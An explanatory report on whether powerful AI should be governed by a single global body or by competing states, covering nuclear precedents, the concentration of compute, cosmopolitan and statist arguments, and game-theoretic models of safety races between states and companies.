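# Who should govern powerful AI: one global body or competing states?

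## What would it mean to govern powerful AI, and who does so now?

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions and customs through which people control how AI systems are made and used. National law can handle much of this for modest systems. It is harder to settle who should govern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the superintelligence that may come after it, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Some people think institutions that answer to humanity as a whole should govern such systems, since an accident or a seizure of power in one country could harm all the others. Their opponents would leave control divided among states, because they expect global institutions to fail, to serve the states and elites that already hold power, or to become tyrannical.

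"Control" here covers at least four decisions:

- who may build the strongest systems;
- who sets the safety rules, and who enforces them;
- who may use the systems once they exist;
- who receives the benefits.

A person can want a global answer to one of these questions and a national answer to the rest. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) already treats them separately for nuclear technology. Five states may keep nuclear weapons. The other members promise not to build any and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in return they get help with civilian nuclear power.

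A company can keep an AI model on its own servers and let customers reach it only through an online interface, so that millions of people use a system that none of them possesses. Frontier AI takes vast amounts of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, so a rule about who may build it is largely a rule about chips and data centres.

### States, and what might stand above them

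Sovereignty is a state's recognised right to make final decisions within its territory. No state has this right over another, so scholars of international relations call the world of states an anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above them. Such a world can still be orderly, with treaties, embassies and a great deal of trade. Realism is the theory that states in an anarchy put their own security and power first. A realist expects a government to keep an AI treaty as long as the treaty serves those ends.

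Cosmopolitans start from persons instead. Moral cosmopolitanism is the view that every person counts equally, whatever their country. Institutional cosmopolitanism adds that some political authority should therefore be above states. But someone can believe that a farmer in Malawi matters as much as an engineer in California and still think that separate, competing states will protect both better than a common authority would.

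A common authority can also be either international or supranational. Member governments direct an international body, and they can usually block its decisions or leave. A supranational body can bind all its members, including those that voted against a decision. The European Union comes closest to this, since its regulations apply in member states without national parliaments having to pass them. For AI, the main difference might be what happens when a laboratory tries to start a forbidden training run, the long computation that produces a model. An international monitor would report the run and leave the response to governments, while a supranational agency might hold a technical lock that prevents it from starting.

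In this report, a global body is an institution open to all states that can make and enforce binding rules on AI. A world government would be a single authority above all states, with the power to make and enforce final decisions on everything. Many people who want a global body for AI do not want a world government, though some critics doubt that such a body could work without becoming one.

### From open rivalry to a world monopoly

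One can rank the possible arrangements by how much of their final say governments hand over.

The lowest level is open rivalry, in which each state builds what it can and hinders the others where it can, with no need for an institution. American export controls on advanced chips are a fair example. The United States can impose them alone because chipmakers abroad depend on American design software.

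At the next level up, two rivals keep building AI but agree to talk about it. In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI", but "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the wording does not show that the two governments agreed to discuss superintelligence in the sense defined above.

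The next form of governance is a club of like-minded states. The G7, a group of rich democracies, has one for AI called the Hiroshima Process. Other plans are more ambitious. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), for example, calls on democracies to pull ahead in AI infrastructure while they still can. Clubs sometimes grow. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, began inside the G7 and now has about 40 members.

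A treaty with inspectors requires more of states, because they have to let foreigners examine their facilities. The usual model is the IAEA, but its most intrusive powers apply to states without nuclear weapons, and the great powers have never accepted the same treatment for their own arsenals. This is a problem for AI because the laboratories most in need of inspection are in the great powers.

Joint ownership goes further than inspection. The member states of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, own it jointly, and several proposals for a shared AI laboratory are named after it. A "CERN for AI" could exist alongside national and private laboratories. The strongest form of governance would be a world authority that held the only frontier systems and prevented anyone else from building them. No such authority exists for any technology. The closest attempt was the Acheson–Lilienthal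 Report of 1946, an American plan to put uranium and thorium under international control from the mine onwards, which failed.

The higher rungs of this ladder are not necessarily better, and the lower ones can lead to them. For example, talks between the United States and the Soviet Union eventually produced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now has about 190 parties.

### Who enforces, and at what stage

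The ladder leaves out companies and professions, and it barely covers when in a technology's life the rules take hold. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, sort the options by who enforces the rules and at what stage: development, proliferation (the spread of the technology to new holders) or deployment. They look for the weak point in each of the nine resulting forms of governance.

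| Who enforces | Stage | Form, with a precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms and professions | Development | Agreed limits on research (the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA) | Needs consensus; peer pressure loses to profit and national security |
| Firms and professions | Proliferation | Publication norms (a physicist's decision in 1940 to withhold the idea of a plutonium bomb) | Slows the spread only at the margin; spies can get round it |
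| Firms and professions | Deployment | Soft law, such as professional standards | No penalty beyond the disapproval of peers |
| States | Development | Technology caps (the Biological Weapons Convention) | Major powers have not capped a powerful weapon that had no substitute |
| States | Proliferation | Non-proliferation (the NPT) | Outsiders resent it, members bend it, and members may keep racing one another |
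| States | Deployment | National standards (the EU's AI Act) | Countries can gain by cutting corners; secret military work escapes |
| Bodies above states | Development | International verification (the IAEA) | Needs intrusive inspection, which a single great power could refuse |
| Bodies above states | Proliferation | International monopoly (the Acheson–Lilienthal plan) | Immense power for whoever captures it |
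| Bodies above states | Deployment | International regulation (the World Trade Organization) | Reaches civilian products but not a military race |

Professional self-governance has already proved weak in AI. Biologists working on recombinant DNA paused their own experiments and then, at Asilomar in 1975, agreed on safety measures that shaped their field for years. When AI researchers held their own Asilomar conference, they agreed on principles but no concrete measures to contain risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to incentives. A scientist who breaks a professional norm risks her reputation, which is a small loss compared with the chance to gain a fortune or shift the balance of power.

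Among the multilateral options, they favour non-proliferation with agreed norms of use, which they call NPT+, at least for feasibility. The leading states have reason to support it because it preserves their lead, and tracking goods between countries is less invasive than monitoring what happens inside them. Whether it would make anyone safe depends on whether better AI systems eventually stop bringing a further advantage, which nobody can yet check. Once the nuclear superpowers could each survive a first strike and hit back, one more warhead added little, and they could agree to limits. If a better AI system always brings a further advantage, the leading states will go on taking risks against each other, and keeping the technology from everyone else will not help much.

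Caps on development would address that problem directly, but Emery-Xu and colleagues went through arms control treaties back to 1868 and found no case of major powers accepting verified limits on a powerful military technology for which they had no replacement. The Biological Weapons Convention fits this pattern because the major powers that signed it had nuclear weapons, which served the same purpose better. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a harder case because it sends inspectors into the great powers. It fits only if those powers had better weapons to fall back on, which is plausible but leaves the finding more open to interpretation than it first appears. A less familiar objection is that a cap holds the competitors close together, which could leave more of them within reach of a breakthrough and tempted to cheat.

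A monopoly would need less monitoring, because nobody has to examine what others are computing if nobody else has the necessary chips. The drawback is capture, in which the actors an institution was meant to restrain, or a narrow group of its members, come to steer it. Poorer countries would have good reason to fear this.

A single state or company might also come to govern powerful AI without any agreement, by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others if it chose to. Emery-Xu and colleagues list this de facto hegemony alongside NPT+, verified limits and an international monopoly as outcomes that could govern military AI, but they do not claim to know which of the four would work best.

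### Who holds power now

On paper, many institutions govern AI. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites a Council of Europe inventory of 154 initiatives by national authorities and 166 by international organisations between 2015 and 2021. It calls the result a "regime complex", a set of overlapping arrangements with no central institution and no clear hierarchy. AI had no equivalent of the World Trade Organization, which is at the centre of trade governance. Several of the best-known global texts, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, were soft law that no one could enforce.

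The power to build AI is far more concentrated, and private companies hold much of it. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174 on this index. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, also an American company. The seven models with the highest estimated training compute all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, according to Our World in Data, though about half of notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

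The companies that make the best AI models do not always own the computers they use. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator who wanted to control the building of frontier AI would therefore have to deal with only a few firms, most of them under US jurisdiction.

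According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Epoch bases its country estimates on customs records and domestic production figures. The gap between the two countries seems to be widening. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026 alone. These figures measure where chips are, which is not quite the same as who controls them.

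Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute China has. Even so, Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to come near closing the gap with the big American firms. Domestic production is also unlikely to close it soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

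That leaves about 18% of new compute for every other country combined. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that the billions of people in those countries have little say over what AI is for or how it is governed. His essay also cites the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which studied over 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and found that three in four worked for employers in the United States or China. These figures are as relayed by Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026).

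Some of the others do have leverage. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026), and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. The European Union builds few frontier systems, but American companies want access to its market, and it has fined Google billions. Taiwan, the Netherlands and the EU can therefore obstruct or set terms of sale, which gives them some influence over who may build and use powerful AI. Most countries have no equivalent.

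This lopsided distribution affects which arrangements governments will accept. A state that is unsure whether it will win a race has reason to want limits on everyone in case it loses, while one that is confident of winning will prefer rules that keep newcomers out. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that verified limits would be easiest to agree before any country pulls far ahead. Judging by the compute figures, the United States may already have done so. But a state's confidence that it will stay ahead can be misplaced. President Truman insisted, against the advice of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, that the Soviet Union would "never" develop an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949.

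## What is the case for putting AI under a single global body?

Advocates of a global body for AI usually start with how few people now control the technology. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over it, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Two weeks later the Elders, a group of senior statespeople that Nelson Mandela founded, complained that a few mostly private companies in two countries were shaping one of the century's largest upheavals. They wrote that no country could manage the risks alone and that the United States and China should start negotiating common safety standards. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation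 for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

The Elders' principles stop well short of proposing a body that can make and enforce binding rules. They say that cooperation need not slow progress and can leave room for commercial competition, and governments could enforce common standards themselves. The claim that "no country can do this alone" is not enough by itself to justify an authority above countries.

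### From equal worth to a common government

Most arguments for such an authority have the same shape, according to Wiens (2011), in *The Statist Implications of Cosmopolitan Commitments*:

1. Every person counts equally, so everyone has a duty to pursue some goal for all people, such as protecting their human rights.
2. Achieving that goal requires institutions above states.
3. So everyone has a duty to establish institutions above states.

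The first premise is moral cosmopolitanism. The second is a claim about cause and effect, and the first does nothing to support it.

Wiens takes three cosmopolitan reasons for the second premise from the philosopher Simon Caney: states may ignore their duties unless something makes them comply, they may fail to provide goods that would benefit them all, and a global authority could restrain states that abuse their power. Wiens replies that global institutions might defeat their own purpose. Rulers tend to govern well when they depend on their citizens, for example for taxes, and when those citizens can bear the consequences of withholding cooperation. A global scheme that sends money to a government makes it less dependent on its citizens. This is a serious objection to sharing out the profits of AI, but a weak one to inspecting data centres, which would hardly change how a government raises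 its revenue.

Four arguments try to close the gap for AI in particular.

### Those affected should have a say

1. People should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them.
2. Decisions about frontier AI seriously affect everyone.
3. Only a global body could give everyone a say.
4. So a global body should make those decisions.

The first premise is called the all-affected principle. The British political theorist David Held used a similar principle in *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995). As Wiens reconstructs the argument, people have an equal right to take part in the political processes that shape their lives, and democracy protects this right. But in an interconnected world, decisions made abroad also shape their lives, so democracy at home is no longer enough. Held wanted overlapping agencies, from local to global, each with authority over particular issues, rather than a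 world state. An AI agency would fit easily into that scheme.

In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Erman and Furendal apply the principle to AI: since the technology affects everyone, it should arguably be under democratic control. They add that who should have a say, and over what, depends on why one values democracy. Their earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), objects to judging AI governance only by its results, because legitimacy also depends on procedure. On this view, a laboratory that happened to make wise decisions for the whole world would still have no right to make them, and publishing more about its work would not give it that right. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal argue that companies can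 make AI governance more transparent and accountable, but lack the kind of authority that would make it democratic.

The all-affected principle gives implausible results if applied strictly. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will deeply affect all of them, but none of them gets a vote. One alternative, giving a say only to those who must obey a decision, seems too narrow. A farmer in Malawi does not have to obey an American law on data centres, so he would have no say in it even if the resulting AI system could kill him.

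A better comparison might be a factory across the border that could poison his well. He has a strong claim that the factory should not poison it, but no obvious claim to help choose what the factory makes. Similarly, the principle supports some protection for everyone against a training run that could lead to catastrophe. It gives much weaker support to a global vote on ordinary AI products.

The third premise is also doubtful, because people can have a say through their own governments when those governments negotiate a treaty. Many governments do not represent their people, but a global body made up of their delegates would have the same defect. A body elected by individuals would avoid it, but would give India and China together about a third of the votes, which few other states would accept.

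### One careless state can endanger the rest

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a circular island where each landowner builds a stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the least careful owner determines how well everyone is protected, and raising any stretch except the lowest makes no one safer. Economists call this kind of protection a weakest-link public good.

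1. An accident with powerful AI in one state, or the theft of a system there, could harm people everywhere.
2. So everyone's safety depends on the state with the poorest safeguards.
3. Some states will keep poor safeguards unless an authority compels them to improve.
4. So there should be an authority that can compel every state.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that AI rules should eventually apply to all countries, so that none can impose unacceptable risks on the rest of humanity. A core group of countries could adopt the first rules, with an agency to set standards and monitor compliance and another body to settle disputes.

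A made-up example shows how much one careless state can add to the total risk. Suppose ten states build frontier AI and each has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a global disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If one state is careless and its own risk is 10%, the total rises to 17.8%. If the nine careful states halved their risks, the total would fall to 14.0%, but bringing the careless state up to their original standard would lower it to 9.6%. So the worst state deserves the most attention, although the other states' efforts also reduce the risk here, unlike on Hirshleifer's island.

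But this does not mean that anyone has to be compelled. The owner of the lowest wall gets flooded along with her neighbours, so she gains nothing by neglecting it. If she has the money and trusts the others to build, she will build too. A state in her position mainly needs help and reassurance. Smallpox was a weakest-link problem, since one infected country could reinfect the rest. The World Health Organization coordinated the eradication campaign without the power to force governments to take part, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

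AI would differ from smallpox if poor safeguards gave a state a commercial or military lead. The state might then accept its share of the danger in return for the advantage. The third premise looks strong only in that case, so it depends on how rivalry between states works.

The case for including every state in a global authority is mostly about the future. Most of the world's AI compute is now in the United States and much of the rest is in China, so an agreement between those two would deal with most of the present danger. That might not last, because thieves can copy a finished model, and as chips and methods improve, more countries will be able to afford what only the leaders can build today.

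### Some inventions might be too dangerous for a divided world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot undo an invention.

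He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew in advance that bombs would be so difficult to build. If they had been easy to build, a few hundred people intent on murder could have destroyed a few hundred cities.

The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

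- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns;
- there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake;
- people and states have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom looks for a way out and rejects the gentler ones as general solutions. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, though he does favour slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would not help much either. Some weapons might need only one willing user in the whole world, and he estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk from easily used weapons by perhaps 5 or 10%. This leaves much better policing within states and much stronger governance between them:

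1. Some future technology may make devastation extremely likely in the default condition.
2. Limits on research and changes in human motives cannot reliably prevent this.
3. So a world that wants reliable protection needs extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them.

The two remedies address different dangers. Bostrom imagines guarding against easy bombs with a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones and software scans for suspicious behaviour. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Each state could run its own system, so a global body becomes necessary only if some states cannot or will not do so, which is the weakest-link argument again.

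Policing does not help when states themselves are the danger. If submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, whichever superpower fired first might have destroyed the other's weapons and survived, and fear of such an attack could alone have started a war. A different problem arises when millions of people each gain a little from an activity that is ruinous in total, as they would if global warming were much worse. A state could make its own citizens stop, but it would still need other states to do the same. Bostrom's argument leads most directly to global governance in these two cases, though a single body is only one form that governance could take. If only two states could launch the devastating attack, a reliable agreement between them would be enough.

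Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of his remedies, such as the risk that an authority able to stop anyone anywhere becomes a tyranny.

How intrusive a global AI body would need to be depends largely on the cost of building frontier systems. These systems need huge data centres, so the body could monitor chips rather than people. In this respect they resemble real nuclear weapons more than the easily made ones Bostrom imagines. If a home computer could one day train something as dangerous, controlling chips would no longer work, and the same argument would call for monitoring people. Anyone who finds that argument convincing should therefore want frontier AI to remain expensive.

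### Everyone has a claim to the benefits

1. Nobody deserves to gain or lose from AI because of where she was born.
2. Left to themselves, the states that host AI companies will keep most of the gains, while everyone shares the risks.
3. So a common authority should see that everyone gets a fair share.

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, comes close to this argument in *The case for global governance of AI* (2024). He writes that even if national laws prevent a race to the bottom, they protect only those lucky enough to live under them. He thinks justice and equality therefore require a global framework, whatever individual countries do.

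The philosopher Thomas Nagel would deny that the duty exists. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), he argued that people owe each other fair shares of wealth and opportunity only when they live under a common sovereign that coerces them and claims to act in their name. They still owe foreigners humanitarian help and respect for their basic rights. On his view, a Kenyan facing starvation is entitled to help from rich Americans but not to a fair share of an American AI company's profits.

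If Nagel is right, the duty to share would arise only after a world sovereign existed, so it could not be the reason for creating one. Nagel expected powerful states to build global institutions for their own benefit first, and thought that people could then demand justice from those institutions.

Cosmopolitans have several replies to Nagel. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel pointed out in 2006 that many relationships fall between sharing a sovereign and having no ties at all. Few countries can realistically leave the World Trade Organization, for example, so it plausibly owes their people more than charity, though less than a state owes its citizens. A. J. Julius noticed that, on Nagel's view, a ruler who coerces people without claiming to act in their name seems to owe them less than one who makes that claim. The United States already uses export controls to restrict what foreign chipmakers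 may sell to China, and it doesn't claim to act in the name of the people affected. It would be odd if the lack of such a claim excused it from treating them fairly.

These replies are persuasive, but they support only a duty to share and leave open who should do the sharing. Rich states could tax AI companies and send the money abroad without any new authority. However, voluntary giving has a poor record. The UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income dates from 1970, and most rich countries have never met it. That is some reason to want a body that can collect the money. Wiens's objection would then apply to how that body spends it. Payments to governments could free rulers from depending on their taxpayers, so the body would do better to pay individuals directly.

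### Coeckelbergh's replies to the critics

Coeckelbergh mainly argues that AI's effects cross borders, that people are responsible for making it benefit humanity as a whole, and that only global cooperation can fully meet this responsibility. He thinks the argument needs neither of its usual supports: the view, modelled on Thomas Hobbes, that states without a common ruler must end up in a ruinous struggle, and a belief in superintelligence. He worries that talk of superintelligence strengthens people like Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who he thinks create the problem and also claim to sell the solution.

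Coeckelbergh prefers not to rely on the risk of disasters that begin abroad and cannot be undone. This makes his conclusion easier to accept, but it also removes the best reasons for a strong global authority, because a country is least able to protect itself against such disasters. By contrast, if a biased hiring program harms applicants in Brazil, Brazil can ban it.

He then considers four objections. One is that global governance would be undemocratic. He answers that it need not mean a world government, and that people could design something more democratic than today's UN. He admits that the UN's advisory body on AI had a rather select membership.

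Other critics call the project unrealistic because they think states will not give up sovereignty. Coeckelbergh points out that states have agreed on rules and agencies for aviation and nuclear technology. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) disputes the nuclear comparison, on the grounds that the danger of nuclear weapons was known and quantifiable from early on and that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown it to everyone. Coeckelbergh concedes that nuclear weapons may be easier to control because they need special materials, though frontier AI needs special chips. His examples show that states can create global agencies, but not that great powers will submit to them.

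The third objection is that countries have different values. Coeckelbergh replies that human rights law has had some success despite such differences, and that statements of AI ethics from around the world are surprisingly alike. But a government can easily endorse fairness or privacy in a text that nobody can enforce. Two governments can sign the same statement and still disagree about whether the police may use AI to monitor a protest, and an enforcement agency would have to decide which of them was right.

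Coeckelbergh responds to concerns that regulation would harm innovation by arguing that companies benefit from stable rules and that many ask for regulation. They may also ask for it because it would burden their smaller rivals, and Coeckelbergh warns that big technology companies could come to dominate the regulation of AI as well as its development.

His answers to the first two objections depend partly on widening the definition of global governance to include councils and voluntary agreements as well as agencies with real authority. The article is therefore a good defence of more cooperation on AI, but someone could agree with all of it and still oppose a single body with the power to enforce its decisions.

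### The case for a world state

Some philosophers think a global body for a single issue is not enough. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish philosopher, argued in *Global Democracy* (2008) that dealing with war, global injustice and environmental damage requires a world government, with a parliament that the world's people elect directly. He rejects Held's plan to divide authority between states and global agencies because one must have final authority when the two conflict, and if states have it, they can ignore the agencies when it matters most.

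If this is right, a global body for AI would either fail or grow into something much larger. The European Union's experience suggests that this claim is too strict. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court declared that the EU's highest court had exceeded its powers, and the EU has kept functioning even though the two courts have never fully settled which of them has the last word. But that dispute was about bond purchases, and a disagreement over whether to halt a rival's superintelligence project would strain such an arrangement far more.

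The political theorist Luis Cabrera argues for a world state on the basis of individual rights. In Wiens's summary, people have a right to develop themselves, which takes resources and opportunities that only a democratic world state can secure for everyone. The philosopher Thomas Pogge starts from a similar concern for human rights but proposes a tax on the extraction of natural resources. The two agree on most of the morality, and their proposals differ largely because they disagree about what would work.

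Alexander Wendt, a political scientist, makes a prediction instead. *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) argues that the world is moving towards a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Two forces drive the process. People and groups want others to recognise them as equals and will fight if they do not, while advances in weapons make fighting ever more costly. Wendt describes five stages, each of which solves a problem that the previous one left:

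1. In a system of states, none accepts the others' right to exist, and all live under threat of conquest.
2. In a society of states, they recognise each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. In a world society, they settle disputes peacefully and recognise each other's citizens too, but nobody has to help the victim if one state turns aggressive.
4. Under collective security, all defend each, but any state can still withdraw.
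5. In a world state, members have given up the right to withdraw, and a common authority guarantees their recognition. They may even keep their own armies, provided that it can command a joint response to threats.

The main objection is that leaders can choose to stop short of a world state. Wendt is famous for arguing that anarchy has no fixed logic and that states make of it what they will. Vaughn Shannon replied in 2005 that, if so, leaders can also decide to stop at any stage or go back to an earlier one. More destructive weapons need not push them onwards either. Nuclear weapons have made the great powers afraid to fight each other, which may have made a world of separate states more stable. Even if Wendt is right about where history is heading, his argument gives no reason to expect a world state before superintelligence.

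## Does rivalry between states make AI more dangerous?

A government can care about safety and still neglect it for fear of falling behind a rival. The rival may have the same fear, even if both only want to be left alone. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. They respond in kind, and the first state may end up in more danger than before.

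The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A state can see a rival's large data centre by satellite, but not whether it is being used to design vaccines or plan cyberattacks.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, ran into this problem in September 2026 when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that work on its risks can keep up. He also asked Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and not to sell powerful chips to China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took this as a sign that the United States wanted "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that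 Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

Xiang has a point. Beijing's alarm is not entirely a misunderstanding, because Amodei does want the democracies to stay ahead. The security dilemma, in which states that want only security can frighten each other, therefore doesn't fully explain that alarm.

### How competition can erode safety

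*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of n teams, which could be companies or countries, racing to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

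A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The number µ measures how much capability matters, compared with skimping on safety, in winning the race to build a given technology. A team gains little by skimping when µ is large, but skimping is a good way to win when µ is small.

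Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, because the AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by e. The gain is therefore εse/µ.
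- It becomes more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. This costs it ε/n.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, they choose complete safety.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams take risks to compensate. A team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

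If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up matters. To win, the runner-up would have to set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. That is worth doing if the leader's safety is above Δ/e, so the leader cuts its safety to Δ/e and stays in front.

With µ set to 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
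|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does knowing where the teams stand. When everyone knows the race is close, the leader has to give up nearly all its precautions, while teams that know nothing about their standing take moderate precautions whatever the real gap is.

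Extra teams do not always increase the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, e is 0.5 and µ is 5, the probability of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that all safety work slows a team down, but some of it improves the product, since customers want AI that does what they ask. Another is that the race ends when somebody wins, but a careless state that finished second could still cause a disaster a year later, even if the winner had been careful. That would make extra teams more dangerous, probably even in the exceptional case.

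The teams in the model also cannot make agreements. This matters most for the result about knowledge, which may not count against states inspecting each other's data centres. Inspectors would tell each state more about its rival's capability, but they could also make a promise to slow down believable, which the model does not account for. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

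The percentages are therefore not reliable estimates of the real risk, but the model does show how competition could lead teams to take risks that none of them would take alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. If all of them merged into a single global project, it would have no rival and, in the model, no reason to accept any risk. This is a good argument for a world monopoly on frontier AI, but it has a large gap. People left out of the project might value its success at only 1 − e, and e could be close to 1 if a narrow group had captured the project.

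### Two states and one choice

A simpler example shows when two states could avoid a race. Each state either restrains itself or races. If both restrain themselves, each gets 3. If either or both race, there is a catastrophe with probability p, which is worth 0 to both. If they escape catastrophe, a lone racer gets 4 and its restrained rival gets 1, while two racers get 2 each. The average payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

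| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1 − p, 4(1 − p) |
| A races | 4(1 − p), 1 − p | 2(1 − p), 2(1 − p) |

If A expects B to race, racing gives A twice as much as restraint unless catastrophe is certain (p = 1). If A expects B to hold back, A gets 3 from restraint and 4(1 − p) from racing, so racing is better only if p is below 1/4.

So when p is below 1/4, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if both race, each gets 2(1 − p), which is less than the 3 each would get if both showed restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If p is 10%, for example, two racers get 1.8 each, while a state that races against a restrained rival gets 3.6. An agreement could still survive if the states faced the same choice repeatedly and could detect cheating.

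When p is above 1/4, mutual restraint is stable because neither state wants to race alone. Mutual racing is also stable, because a state that stopped on its own would cut its payoff from 2(1 − p) to 1 − p. Both states would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, and the only obstacle is that each must believe the other will hold back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

State A should hold back if it thinks the probability that B will hold back is more than (1 − p)/(3p). This threshold is 78% when the risk p is 30%, 50% when p is 40%, and 33% when p is 50%. The more dangerous the race, the less the states need to trust each other. Fear of domination increases the trust they need. If being left behind were worth 0 instead of 1, a state facing a 40% risk would need to be 67% sure that its rival would hold back, rather than 50%.

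Whether states race depends on how large each government believes the risk of an AI disaster to be, and one sceptical government is enough to start a race. If government A thinks the risk is 5% and government B thinks it is 40%, A will race. B will expect this and race too, even though it would have kept an agreement not to.

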